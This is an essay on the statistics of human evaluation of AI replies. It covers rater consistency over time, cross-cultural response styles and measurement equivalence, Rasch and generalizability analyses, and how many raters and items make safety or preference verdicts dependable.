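Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that people were highly consistent when they rated AI replies twice. Eight people rated how similar the two replies in each pair were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again with the replies swapped. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none changed by more than a point. Two raters were within a point of each other only 78 to 84% of the time, so lasting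 differences between people probably mattered more here than in the retests of labels. But the repeats came in the same session, sometimes only a dozen items later, and judging similarity may be easier than judging safety.

### Why answers change

Raters who remember their first answers can look more consistent than they are. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two studies that varied the time between judgments. In one, people matched words between translations, and their agreement with themselves fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale, and inconsistencies increased as the interval grew from minutes to days. A retest within one session therefore probably overstates consistency. There is no standard interval, and a very long one would give people time to change their minds.

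*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that agreement between different raters on the same tweet had a kappa of 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first rater from the last. The researchers suggest fatigue and drifting standards as possible causes. But a kappa of 0.98 is unusually high for judgements of sentiment, and could also mean that raters working at the same time discussed or copied answers.

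If raters tire at different times and in different ways, averaging over many raters removes most of the effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) concerns stress that affects a whole workforce. Suppose a team spends every morning labelling violent material and every afternoon comparing chatbot replies. If the mornings made everyone prefer more soothing replies, the raters would still agree with one another, so checks on agreement would not reveal the problem. In a ranking of AI models, this error belongs to the occasion term, which adding raters does not reduce.

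Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have no results yet. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot replies. Datasets also rarely record what a rater saw beforehand, how long they had worked or when they took breaks.

Order effects are easy to confuse with changes over time. Boerstler and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues all changed the order of presentation between repeats, partly so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Some of the changed answers may come from the new order. A study could separate the two effects by keeping the order the same for half of the repeats. Wrong clicks are a less likely cause, at least for the kidney choices. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and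 participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

People also change their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that the predictions of one person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others changed without a clear pattern. Relying on fewer facts could mean that someone had worked out what matters to them, or that they were bored. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by fatigue, and that choices alone often do not show why someone changed.

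Having raters judge the same item more than twice would help distinguish a change of mind from indecision. Someone who answers "safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, unsafe" has probably changed their mind, while someone who answers "safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe" is probably undecided. With only two answers, the two people could look identical.

Public norms can also change over years. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that events such as the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements could shift a whole population's answers. Raters would then agree with one another in each round but not with their own earlier answers, and a panel's verdict from 2020 may have been reliable then but be out of date now. None of the retests of moral choices, offensive language or AI answers described here lasted much longer than two weeks, so they can't detect such a shift. Aroyo and colleagues repeated their exercise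 after four months, but with mostly new raters.

No published study appears to compare the test-retest consistency of safety or offensiveness ratings between countries. This is a serious gap because inconsistent ratings can make two cultures seem to differ when they don't. Suppose 90% of people in each of two countries consider a reply unsafe. Raters in the first country always give their real opinion, but raters in the second are reading in a foreign language and guess at random a fifth of the time. The second country's figure would be 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), making its people look more tolerant than they are.

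## How to interpret a gap between cultures

When people in one country rate a chatbot's replies more harshly than people in another, the two groups may disagree about the replies, or they may agree but use the scale differently. Health surveys show how such a gap can mislead. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2012) quote the economist Amartya Sen on illness in India. People in Kerala had the longest life expectancy, about 74 years, yet they reported far more illness than people in any other state. States with low life expectancy and poor medical care, such as Bihar, had the lowest rates of reported illness. People with good schools and clinics probably recognise more of their ailments, so the surveys measured awareness of illness as well as illness.

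Researchers who find a gap between cultures have to check whether it reflects a difference of opinion. If it does, they still have to decide whether to count it as error.

### Response styles

A response style is a habit of favouring certain answers whatever the question. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes habits of agreeing, disagreeing, choosing the ends of a scale and choosing the middle. In Harzing's survey of 26 countries, people in Japan agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle most often. People in mainland China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle and made little use of the ends, while people in India and Malaysia did roughly the opposite. Northern and Western Europeans agreed less readily than Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans.

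These habits vary more within cultures than between them. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues studied 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations (*Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*). Differences between groups accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how readily people agreed and in how often they chose the end points. A correction based on a rater's country would therefore be wrong for many individuals.

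Researchers find some habit of this kind almost wherever they look. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,457 sets of questionnaire answers from 15-year-old students, each set covering one scale in one country in one year. In every set, the best-fitting statistical model allowed some students to favour the ends of the scale more than others. This does not show that the effect is large, and the study did not measure gaps between countries. Van de Vijver and van Hemert found preliminary evidence that the habit of agreeing has only a small, though systematic, effect on survey answers. However, *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, a 2009 analysis of international survey data, tentatively found stronger response styles on topics that matter to people personally, which presumably include religion.

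The design of a rubric can make raters look stricter than they are. In DICES, a single "yes" makes a conversation unsafe, so a rater who tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question will look strict. If "no" were the unsafe answer to half of the questions, analysts could distinguish this habit from the rater's judgement about safety.

Extreme responding can also distort comparisons across many countries. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed a survey of love in 45 countries in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*. The original researchers had reported that love grows more intense as countries develop, but that the trend may reverse at high levels of development. When Ulitzsch and colleagues allowed for differences in the use of the scale's end points, they found a curve about half as strong (−0.14 instead of −0.29 in standardised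 units) and could no longer rule out that there was no curve.

Response styles can hide a gap as easily as they create one. Country and region explained so little of the variance in D3CODE's ratings that a large artificial gap in the averages is unlikely. But if people in one country took more offence but also avoided the top of the scale, their average could look ordinary. Harzing and 26 collaborators found smaller differences between countries when people answered in English than when they answered in their own languages, so the AI datasets, which are mostly in English, may also understate differences between cultures.

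### The same view with different ratings

Ratings have measurement equivalence if people in different groups who hold the same view give the same rating. Suppose people in countries A and B consider a chatbot's joke about religion equally harmful, but people in B avoid the ends of the scale, which runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table gives invented average ratings.

| Chatbot reply | Country A | Country B |
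|---|---|---|
| Gives a curt answer | 1 | 2 |
| Calls the user stupid | 3 | 3 |
| Threatens the user | 5 | 4 |
| Makes the joke about religion | 4 | 3.5 |

A developer who blocks every reply that scores above 3.7 would block the joke in country A and allow it in country B, even though people in both countries put it exactly halfway between the insult and the threat. The same difference in how they use the scale makes people in B look more lenient than people in A about the threat and stricter about the curt answer.

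The curt answer, the insult and the threat serve here as anchoring vignettes, fixed examples that show how people use a scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method to measure ideas such as political freedom. A typical survey asks people how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, then asks the same question about invented people, such as a woman without clean drinking water whose neighbours are backing an opposition candidate who is likely to win. Researchers can then see where each person's answer about themselves falls among their answers about the vignettes.

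The method works only if people in both countries see the vignettes the same way and use the rating scale for them as they do for everything else. An alignment evaluation may have trouble meeting the first condition. If people in B really consider threats less serious than people in A do, rescaling B's ratings until the threat ratings match would hide a real disagreement about the joke.

Another correction needs no extra questions. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) subtracted each participant's average over 36 ratings from each of that participant's ratings, then divided the result by the standard deviation of those ratings. This makes someone who uses only 2 to 4 comparable with someone who uses 1 to 5. It also removes every difference in overall level, so it can show that two cultures rank the items differently but not that one finds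 them all more harmful. A rater who gives many 5s may do so because the items seem very harmful to them, and Smith and colleagues warn that such corrections can remove real differences along with rating habits.

Statistical models of extreme responding have a similar weakness, because each assumes a particular definition of the habit. *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compared two common models and found that they define the habit differently and predict different probabilities for each answer. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several corrections and reporting how much the result changes.

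Changing the task may work better than correcting the answers. Harzing and collaborators found that people gave fewer middle and extreme answers on a seven-point scale than on a five-point one, but the longer scale did little to reduce habitual agreement or disagreement. Asking people to rank the options removed all four habits. Ranking suits a comparison of AI models, but it can't replace a pass mark, because the best of five replies may still be unacceptable.

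### A gap that equivalence tests could not explain

In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a ten-question measure of how empathic a system seems. They showed 200 people in mainland China a video in Mandarin and compared their answers with those of 200 people, mostly in Europe, who had used the English version. Each participant saw either one of two companions that expressed empathy or one of two plain apps that did not.

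The researchers checked for equivalence in three steps:

- The questions should fall into the same groups in both languages.
- Each question should be equally closely related to the quality that its group measures.
- People who see the same amount of that quality should give the same average answer to each question.

The Chinese version passed all three, although one fit index was slightly outside its recommended limit. The two samples gave the empathic companions similar scores, but the Chinese participants scored the plain apps much higher. On emotional responsiveness, the medians for these apps differed by up to 52 points out of 100.

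Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the gap. Chinese participants may avoid strong rejections, the two recruitment companies may supply different kinds of people, or a lack of empathy may mean something different in China. Their tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, if avoiding strong rejections raises a person's answers to all ten questions by a similar amount, the result looks the same as a higher opinion of the app. Using anchoring vignettes and recruiting both samples through the same company would have helped to separate the explanations.

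### When particular items or raters behave differently

Some gaps between cultures come from a few items. Differential item functioning occurs when people from two groups who are alike overall, which here would mean equally strict, respond differently to a particular item. Suppose that, among raters who call about 20 of 100 replies unsafe, 30% of those in country A and 60% of those in country B object to a joke about religion. The odds of objecting are 0.43 in A and 1.5 in B, a ratio of 3.5. The Mantel–Haenszel test, which Stanford AIMS Lab describes as the most widely used check, makes this comparison separately at each level of strictness and combines the ratios. A combined ratio near 1 means the item works the same way in both groups.

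If people in B are harsher about every reply, matching raters on strictness removes the difference, and no single item stands out. The test finds only items that depart from the general pattern, so it complements anchoring vignettes but does not replace them.

Translation is one cause of such departures. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), 102 AI models answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. Some problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved through much of the range. Dhar and colleagues traced these shifts to specific problems rather than whole languages. They used the most stable quarter of the problems to align each language's scale with the English one, then looked for other problems that had shifted. Because the test-takers were AI models, human readers might have trouble with different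 translations.

A translated rubric can go wrong in the same way. One statement in the empathy questionnaire is "The system sympathized with me". The usual Chinese word for sympathy often implies pity, so with a literal translation, Chinese participants could have rated whether the system pitied them. Schmidmaier and colleagues' translators chose a word closer to empathy instead.

A gap can also arise because some raters lack context, as with the joke about Harlem. A test for differential item functioning could flag both that joke and the comment about the Catholic Church, though the joke probably involves a missed reference and the comment a difference in values. Evaluators can tell these causes apart by asking raters to explain what the text means. A rater who explains the reference correctly and still finds the joke harmless has not misread it.

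Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater's severity changes with the kind of content. A rater might judge most replies with average severity but be unusually harsh on jokes that mock their own religion. If many raters in a country share that pattern, the result is a cultural gap on that one subject, which an average over all subjects may hide.

### A Rasch analysis of human and AI raters

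A Rasch model can estimate general severity and these more specific departures together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to compare people with AI models. They used a dataset in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social-media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine AI models answered the same questions about some of the comments.

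The model predicts how a rater chooses between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(chance of the more hateful answer ÷ chance of the less hateful one) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold of the rater − step between the answers

When the right-hand side is zero, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. A rater whose threshold is one unit lower chooses the more hateful answer 2.7 times as often as the other. (Sachdeva and Boudol call the threshold "severity", but a high value belongs to someone who is slow to call anything hateful.)

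Sachdeva and Boudol put the AI models on the human scale by fixing the comments' and questions' values at their estimates from human ratings and letting only the remaining terms vary. All nine AI models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (correlation of 0.52).

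The average threshold hid differences between questions. The AI models were more likely than their thresholds predicted to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it dehumanising or a call for violence or genocide. All nine models were also more likely than predicted to judge comments about Muslims hateful, and most were less likely to judge comments about gay people hateful.

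The AI models agreed closely about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), even though the answers to that question did not work as successive degrees because the steps between them were out of order. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, one model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by 46%. Two national panels could likewise differ because they received the questions in different orders.

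The study provides no evidence of a gap between cultures, because its comments are mostly in English and it compares people with AI models. Its method could find one if it were applied to countries instead of AI models. The threshold would then measure a country's general severity, and additional terms would identify the questions or subjects on which its severity differs.

An analyst would first have to decide whose ratings set the scale. If American ratings fixed the values of the comments, every other country's views would appear as departures from American ones. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, object more generally that models of this family put everyone on one common scale, so raters with a different idea of harm appear to fit the model poorly. Rasch analysts treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the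 concept, but they still have to interpret it.

### Whether a real gap is error

Even after all these checks, people in two countries may understand a reply in the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Researchers hold three views of such disagreement.

The oldest view is that there is one standard, each rating is an imperfect reading of it, and averaging removes the noise. This is clearly right when the standard is a developer's own policy. The retest studies also support it, because they show that many answers are slips rather than distinct perspectives. But slips that are equally common everywhere tend to cancel out in a country's average, so they can't explain a gap that reappears whenever researchers recruit new people from the same two countries.

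Some researchers, including Lora Aroyo, Chris Welty and Barbara Plank, treat disagreement as information to keep, a view many supporters call perspectivism. Labelling the comment about the Catholic Church "not offensive", for example, discards the objections from more traditional countries, which a developer with users there needs to know about. Disagreement can also show that an item is ambiguous or that a rubric combines two questions, as the psychiatrists' disagreement over disclaimers did. If being offensive just means that people take offence, there may be no further fact for the majority to be right about.

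A third view is that some judgements are mistaken however many people hold them. Most people in a country might find a joke about a despised minority harmless because they are not its target and do not know what follows from such jokes. Their agreement would reliably show what they accept, but it would be poor evidence of whether the joke does harm. People have revised widely shared moral views before, including the acceptance of slavery, and they usually describe this as correcting an error rather than changing their tastes. But it is hard to decide who may declare a majority wrong, and a developer that overrules raters abroad may just be enforcing its own staff's opinions.

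Ratings of AI-generated images show how much the choice of standard matters. Using the DIVE images, Mishra and colleagues tested whether a reference panel was more likely to call an image unsafe when a demographic group gave it a higher harm score. The link was weakest for East Asian and Latino groups when the panel consisted of trained raters who followed guidelines, but weakest for Black groups when it consisted of the rest of the crowd. The same Black raters therefore looked like poor judges of severity only when compared with the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to marginalised people that the crowd tended to miss. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and all the raters lived in Britain or the United States. They advise against using such measures to exclude a group.

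The three views suit different questions. A single standard makes sense for questions about facts or a developer's policy, and perspectivism for questions about what people find acceptable. The third view matters most when the people who rate a reply are not the people it could hurt. Under many rubrics, raters judge only whether a reply is "safe" and have to guess which of these questions they are answering.

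### Culture as a fixed or random facet

Analysts can use generalizability theory to estimate how large a gap is and whether it would recur with new raters. They decide for themselves whether to count the gap as error when they choose to treat culture as random or fixed.

In the earlier invented example, with 20 raters from one culture, the lasting difference between models, σ²p, was 0.20, and the tendency of cultures to rank the models differently, σ²pc, was 0.06. If culture is random, the raters' culture is one of many that could have taken part, and σ²pc counts as error:

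G = 0.20 ÷ 0.29 = 0.69

If culture is fixed, the evaluators care only about this culture. Its particular preferences are now part of what they want to measure, so σ²pc moves into the universe score:

G = 0.26 ÷ 0.29 = 0.90

Both calculations use the same ratings. The first figure describes how well the ranking would hold for people in other cultures, and the second how well it would hold for other people in the same culture. Which figure to use depends on whom the verdict is for, so it can't be decided statistically. A developer needs the first if it sells a chatbot worldwide, but can use the second if it sells only in one country.

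The same components predict that the rankings from two cultures would correlate at 0.77 (0.20 ÷ 0.26) if each culture had unlimited raters, prompts and occasions. Better measurement within each culture could not raise the correlation above this.

When several cultures are fixed, the average ranking can be reliable without matching the preference of any one culture. Suppose a developer sells in exactly two countries and recruits ten raters from each. With both countries fixed, G for the average ranking is 0.89, but that ranking could still put first a model that is everyone's second choice. That model may be a sensible compromise.

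A difference in response style can also be mistaken for a difference in cultural preference in these calculations. If people in country A give three models average scores of 1, 3 and 5, and people in B give them 2, 3 and 4, both countries rank the models identically. There is still an interaction between model and culture, because the gaps between models are smaller in B. Some of σ²pc in a real study could therefore come from how people use the scale.

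### Ways to report a verdict

The thirteen ratings of the comment about the Catholic Church support four different reports, depending on how the evaluators combine them.

| Form of verdict | Result for the comment | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | Not offensive, by eight votes to five | One decision for a mixed population |
| Separate scores by culture | Not offensive to the secular group, offensive to the traditional group | Products that can differ between markets |
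| Full distribution | 62% took no offence and 38% took some | Finding out how divided people are |
| Unsafe if any group says so | Offensive | Serious harms that fall on one group |

A pooled score is easy to produce and gives a clear answer, but one that depends on how many people each group contributes. Suppose 10% of people in one country, 15% in a second and 60% in a third object to a reply. On a panel with equal numbers from each country, 28% would object and the reply would pass easily, although most people in the third country reject it. Weighting the countries by their share of users would make the score represent users better, but a small country would then count for even less.

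Separate scores reveal the third country's objection. They require a full panel in each culture, so the cost grows with the number of cultures, and small panels will produce some gaps by chance. The developer must also decide which score applies to a Nigerian user in London. If the developer lets each country's majority set the rules, the chatbot may insult a minority wherever most people approve of the insult.

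Reporting the full distribution of ratings preserves minority opinions without sorting people into cultures. It requires many raters per item, and it includes mistakes as well as considered opinions. Pooling the ratings can also hide a cultural divide, because a reply that half the people in every country reject has the same distribution as one that everyone in half the countries rejects. Someone must still decide how many objections make a reply unacceptable.

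The rule "unsafe if any group says so" protects groups that would lose a pooled vote, but it produces more false alarms as the number of groups grows. Suppose 30% of people in each of eight cultures object to a reply, so no culture has a majority against it. A panel of five people from one culture still has a 16% chance of a majority voting "unsafe". With one such panel per culture, the chance that at least one panel votes "unsafe" is 76%. Panels of 25 would reduce that 76% to 13%.

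The rule also gives every group a veto, and adding raters would not solve that problem. If most people in one culture object to any neutral mention of homosexuality, a chatbot that follows the rule would have to withhold sexual-health advice from gay users everywhere. Evaluators could limit the veto to groups that a reply might directly harm, but they would then have to define harm, and people in different cultures may disagree about that too.

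## How many raters and items a dependable verdict needs

When an evaluator distrusts a panel's verdict, a D study can estimate whether recruiting more raters would help before anyone pays for them.

### Raters, cultures and occasions

The table applies the earlier formula and its invented components to five designs for ranking AI models on 100 prompts.

| Design | Ratings per model | Error in the ranking | G |
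|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters from one culture | 2,000 | 0.090 | 0.69 |
| 200 raters from one culture | 20,000 | 0.085 | 0.70 |
| 5 raters, one from each of five cultures | 500 | 0.057 | 0.78 |
| 20 raters, four from each of five cultures | 2,000 | 0.041 | 0.83 |
| The same 20 raters on two occasions | 4,000 | 0.030 | 0.87 |

Increasing a panel from 20 raters to 200 in one culture takes 18,000 more ratings of each model and raises G by about 0.01. The extra raters cut the error from individual preferences from 0.0050 to 0.0005, but the model-by-culture term, σ²pc, stays at 0.06 because everyone on the panel comes from the same culture. With unlimited raters, G would be 0.70, and with unlimited prompts as well, it would be only 0.71.

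Spreading the original 20 raters over five cultures divides the 0.06 by five without requiring more ratings. Even five people from five cultures produce a more dependable ranking than 200 people from a single culture.

With five cultures, the largest remaining error is the 0.02 from the occasion, which a second occasion halves. This need not double the cost, because the raters could score 50 of the prompts on one day and the other 50 a month later, which also gives a G of 0.87. The calculation assumes that whatever shifts the ranking on a given day affects all raters and prompts alike, as a news story about one of the developers might.

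All these figures treat culture as random. A developer that sells in only one country gets a G of 0.90 with 20 raters from that country, and would get 0.91 with 200.

Cost also matters, since a new culture usually means a new recruitment company and perhaps a translation. As Marcoulides (1993) notes in *Maximizing Power in Generalizability Studies Under Budget Constraints*, finding the best design is not simple when resources are limited. For this part of the problem, though, there is a short rule:

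raters per culture = √[(cost of adding a culture ÷ cost of adding a rater) × (σ²p(r:c) ÷ σ²pc)]

If adding a culture costs as much as adding 15 raters, the invented variance components give √(15 × 0.10 ÷ 0.06) = 5 raters per culture. This formula leaves out the small residual term.

### Simulated comparisons of two AI models

With no full set of real variance components to work from, some researchers have used simulations to ask how many ratings a comparison needs. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, worked as follows:

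1. They fitted a statistical distribution to the ratings in a real dataset, so that simulated items differed from one another, and simulated raters disagreed, about as much as the real ones.
2. They generated ratings from an imaginary human panel and from two imaginary AI models whose job is to predict people's ratings. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, so no model could do better. Model B drew from a slightly distorted version.
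3. They scored both models against the panel and tested whether A's advantage was larger than chance would produce.
4. They repeated this thousands of times with different numbers of items and of responses per item.

Five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common ways of scoring the models. One is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer to an item and the panel's mean rating. With 1,000 items, telling A from B on this score took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all. When Homan and colleagues held the total number of ratings fixed, results improved with fewer items and more responses per item, up to 100.

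Suppose half of all people would call a comment toxic. The share in a panel of five will typically differ from that by about 22 percentage points, so even a perfect model will seem far off when scored, and that noise hides B's defects. More ratings per item reduce the noise.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, adapted the method to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". They found that, for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one score, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Their results differ sharply between two scores, accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most frequent answer matches the panel's. Total variation compares the full spread of the model's answers with the panel's.

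| Dataset | Ratings needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Ratings needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

These figures use the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result at the smallest successful budget, so somewhat fewer or more raters per item might also have worked.

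The 1,000-rating figure may not carry over to real AI models. At 140 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover seven comments, and the DICES-350 design covers six conversations. Tests this small work in the simulation because B is a distorted copy of A, so B doesn't tend to do better on any kind of comment. Real AI models have different strengths (σ²pi in the D study), so a test of seven prompts could easily favour the wrong one.

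The simulated models also differed greatly, with about 30% of B's answers coming from an unrelated distribution. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot would usually face a much smaller difference. Increasing the number of responses per item meant collecting more from the AI models as well as from people, so part of the benefit came from asking each model more often. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the strongest significance test, the best designs for total variation on these three datasets had only five to seven raters per item. They have not checked the predictions against newly collected ratings because that was beyond their budget.

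In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty say that practitioners often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results. Using more than ten raters is sound advice for anyone who wants the range of opinion on each item, but the estimate of 1,000 ratings is too optimistic for models that are close in quality.

### When the same people rate many items

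Both simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person, but in Stanford Toxicity one harsh rater affects all 20 comments in a batch.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, replaced the fitted distributions with resampled real ratings. On Stanford Toxicity, accuracy required 500 ratings when they ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when they kept each batch of comments together with its raters. One rater per comment was best for accuracy in both cases. For mean absolute error, keeping batches and raters together raised the number of ratings required from 500 to 1,000 and the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20.

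In the 2025 simulation, which did not track raters, the budget required for accuracy was also 2,500, so the fivefold increase is less surprising than it seems. On DICES-350, accuracy required 5,000 ratings with or without tracking raters, though the evidence at that budget was weaker with tracking. The researchers tested only a few budget sizes, so their results would not show smaller changes.

Narrowing the gap between the models had a larger effect there. When the researchers distorted 20% of B's answers instead of 30% and tracked the raters, accuracy could not separate the models on DICES-350 with any number of ratings up to 50,000. Mean absolute error needed 2,500 ratings, with 100 raters per conversation. Accuracy considers only the most frequent answer, so it can fail to show that a model misjudges how many people disagree when the model gets the majority answer right.

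### Why single ratings can give a more stable ranking

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per item in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, an earlier study of machine translation. They had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents. The study covered 15 sets of translations into German and 13 into Chinese, nearly all by machines. Three people rated each translation, which produced almost 140,000 ratings of short passages.

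The researchers simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They then measured how often a second study reproduced the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

The error formula shows why. If each of N items has its own K raters, the error variance of the average score is

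error variance = (σ²item + σ²within ÷ K) ÷ N

Here σ²item is the variation between items and σ²within is the variation between ratings of the same item. With a fixed budget of B ratings, N equals B ÷ K, so

error variance = (K × σ²item + σ²within) ÷ B

The second term does not depend on how the evaluator divides the ratings, since all B ratings help average out the raters' noise. The first term grows with K, so one rater per item is best.

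*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case that can be adapted to raters, although its subject is repeated answers from an AI model. Suppose the share of people who object to a reply varies evenly across replies, from nobody to everybody. Then σ²item is 1/12 and σ²within averages 1/6. Doubling the raters per reply cuts the error variance by a third, and an unlimited number cuts it by two thirds. Doubling the number of replies cuts it by half each time. With 1,000 ratings, the choices are:

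| Raters per reply | Replies | Standard error of the average share who object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.3 points |

The same reasoning applies when comparing two AI models on the same prompts. Each prompt's score is then the difference between the two models' scores, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of that difference into the same two parts.

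Riley and colleagues suggest that the best number of ratings per item depends on whether raters or items are the greater source of noise. According to the formula, noisy raters reduce the advantage of single ratings but do not reverse it. Their data fit this explanation. Raters who disagreed about individual documents largely agreed about the systems over all the documents they shared. The correlation between two raters' rankings of the systems rose from 0.40 on a single document to 0.69 on all of them for German, and from 0.29 to 0.85 for Chinese.

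The result depends on two conditions. One is that many people share the rating. Raters differ in severity, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points in D3CODE. If only three such people rated all 1,000 replies, differences in severity would leave a standard error of about 0.46 points in the average score, and adding replies would not reduce it.

Evaluators who want to rank models can remove the effect of rater severity by having the same person rate every model's answer to a given prompt. In the translation study, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking for German, compared with assigning translations to raters at random. Rescaling each rater's scores afterwards also helped, but mainly when the work had been badly distributed among raters.

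The other condition is that new items cost nothing. If a clinician has to write each scenario, the best number of raters per item is

K = √[(cost of an item ÷ cost of a rating) × (σ²within ÷ σ²item)]

In the table, σ²within is twice σ²item. If a scenario costs as much as 18 ratings, K is √(2 × 18), or six raters.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports collecting fewer ratings per item when the aim is to cover many items. In three collections of emotion labels, the first vote from a panel improved predictions of its other votes about three times as much as the second did. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget of ratings over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The researchers claim this only for these collections.

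Adding items does not make up for drawing all the raters from one culture. With the invented components and raters from a single culture, spending the 2,000 ratings per model on 2,000 prompts with one rater each, instead of 100 prompts with 20 raters each, would raise G only from 0.69 to 0.71.

### When one rating per item is not enough

Suppose 1,000 people each rate a different reply, and 500 of them object. This could happen because half of all people object to every reply, or because everyone objects to half of the replies. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases with only one rating per reply, and needs several ratings of the same reply to learn how opinion divides on it.

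The number of raters needed depends on the precision required. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) started with about 1,000 labels per example and drew smaller random samples from them. With 15 or 20 labels, the spread of answers was on average close to that of the full 1,000. But if half of people object to a reply, an estimate of that share from 20 raters still has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 22 percentage points. With 100 raters, the margin falls to about 10 points.

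In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) also arrive at about 20 raters per comment. They measured polarization, which is high when ratings of a comment cluster around separate answers instead of one, and estimated how much of it they could attribute to groups such as men and women. The estimates became steadier as they sampled more raters per comment, but improved little beyond that number, and some instability remained even with many more. Only the DICES datasets had enough raters to show this.

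That figure applies to patterns across a whole dataset. The measure needs at least three people from a group, and a panel of 20 would on average include only two members of a group that makes up a tenth of the rater pool. Evaluators can't fix this by pooling the answers to different comments, because if women object to one comment and men to another, the pooled answers of both groups look divided and the link with gender disappears.

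A moderation team deciding on a single reply can make its verdict more dependable only by having more people rate that reply. If 80% of the rater pool would call the reply unsafe, the majority of a five-person panel will agree with them 94% of the time. If only 60% would, the majority will agree with them 68% of the time with five raters and 85% with 25, and the team needs about 65 raters to reach 95%.

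The team does not know the true share in advance, so it could start with five raters and recruit more whenever they disagree. This saves money on clear cases but misses some contested ones, since five raters will be unanimous about 9% of the time on a reply that divides people 60 to 40.

*Minimizing the number of observations* (1988) gives a formula for reaching a chosen coefficient:

raters needed = [target ÷ (1 − target)] × (error variance of one rating ÷ σ²p)

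For a target reliability of 0.80, the first part is four. For the three psychiatrists who rated AI replies about mental health, the reliability of a single rating implies that reaching this target would take ten psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries. Ten to 16 might be enough to rank the replies on boundaries, since raters' severity does not matter for ranking. For the contentious comments in D3CODE, treating the agreement coefficients within each region as intraclass correlations implies 25 to 41 raters per comment.

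### Close contests and pass marks

Some evaluations show people two models' answers and ask which is better. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple estimate of the judgements needed for a 90% chance of detecting that one model is preferred:

judgements = 2.63 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²

A dependable verdict that one model is better than another takes 263 judgements if the better model wins 60% of the time, about 730 if it wins 56%, about 1,050 at 55% and about 6,600 at 52%. Inconclusive results from a few hundred judgements are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

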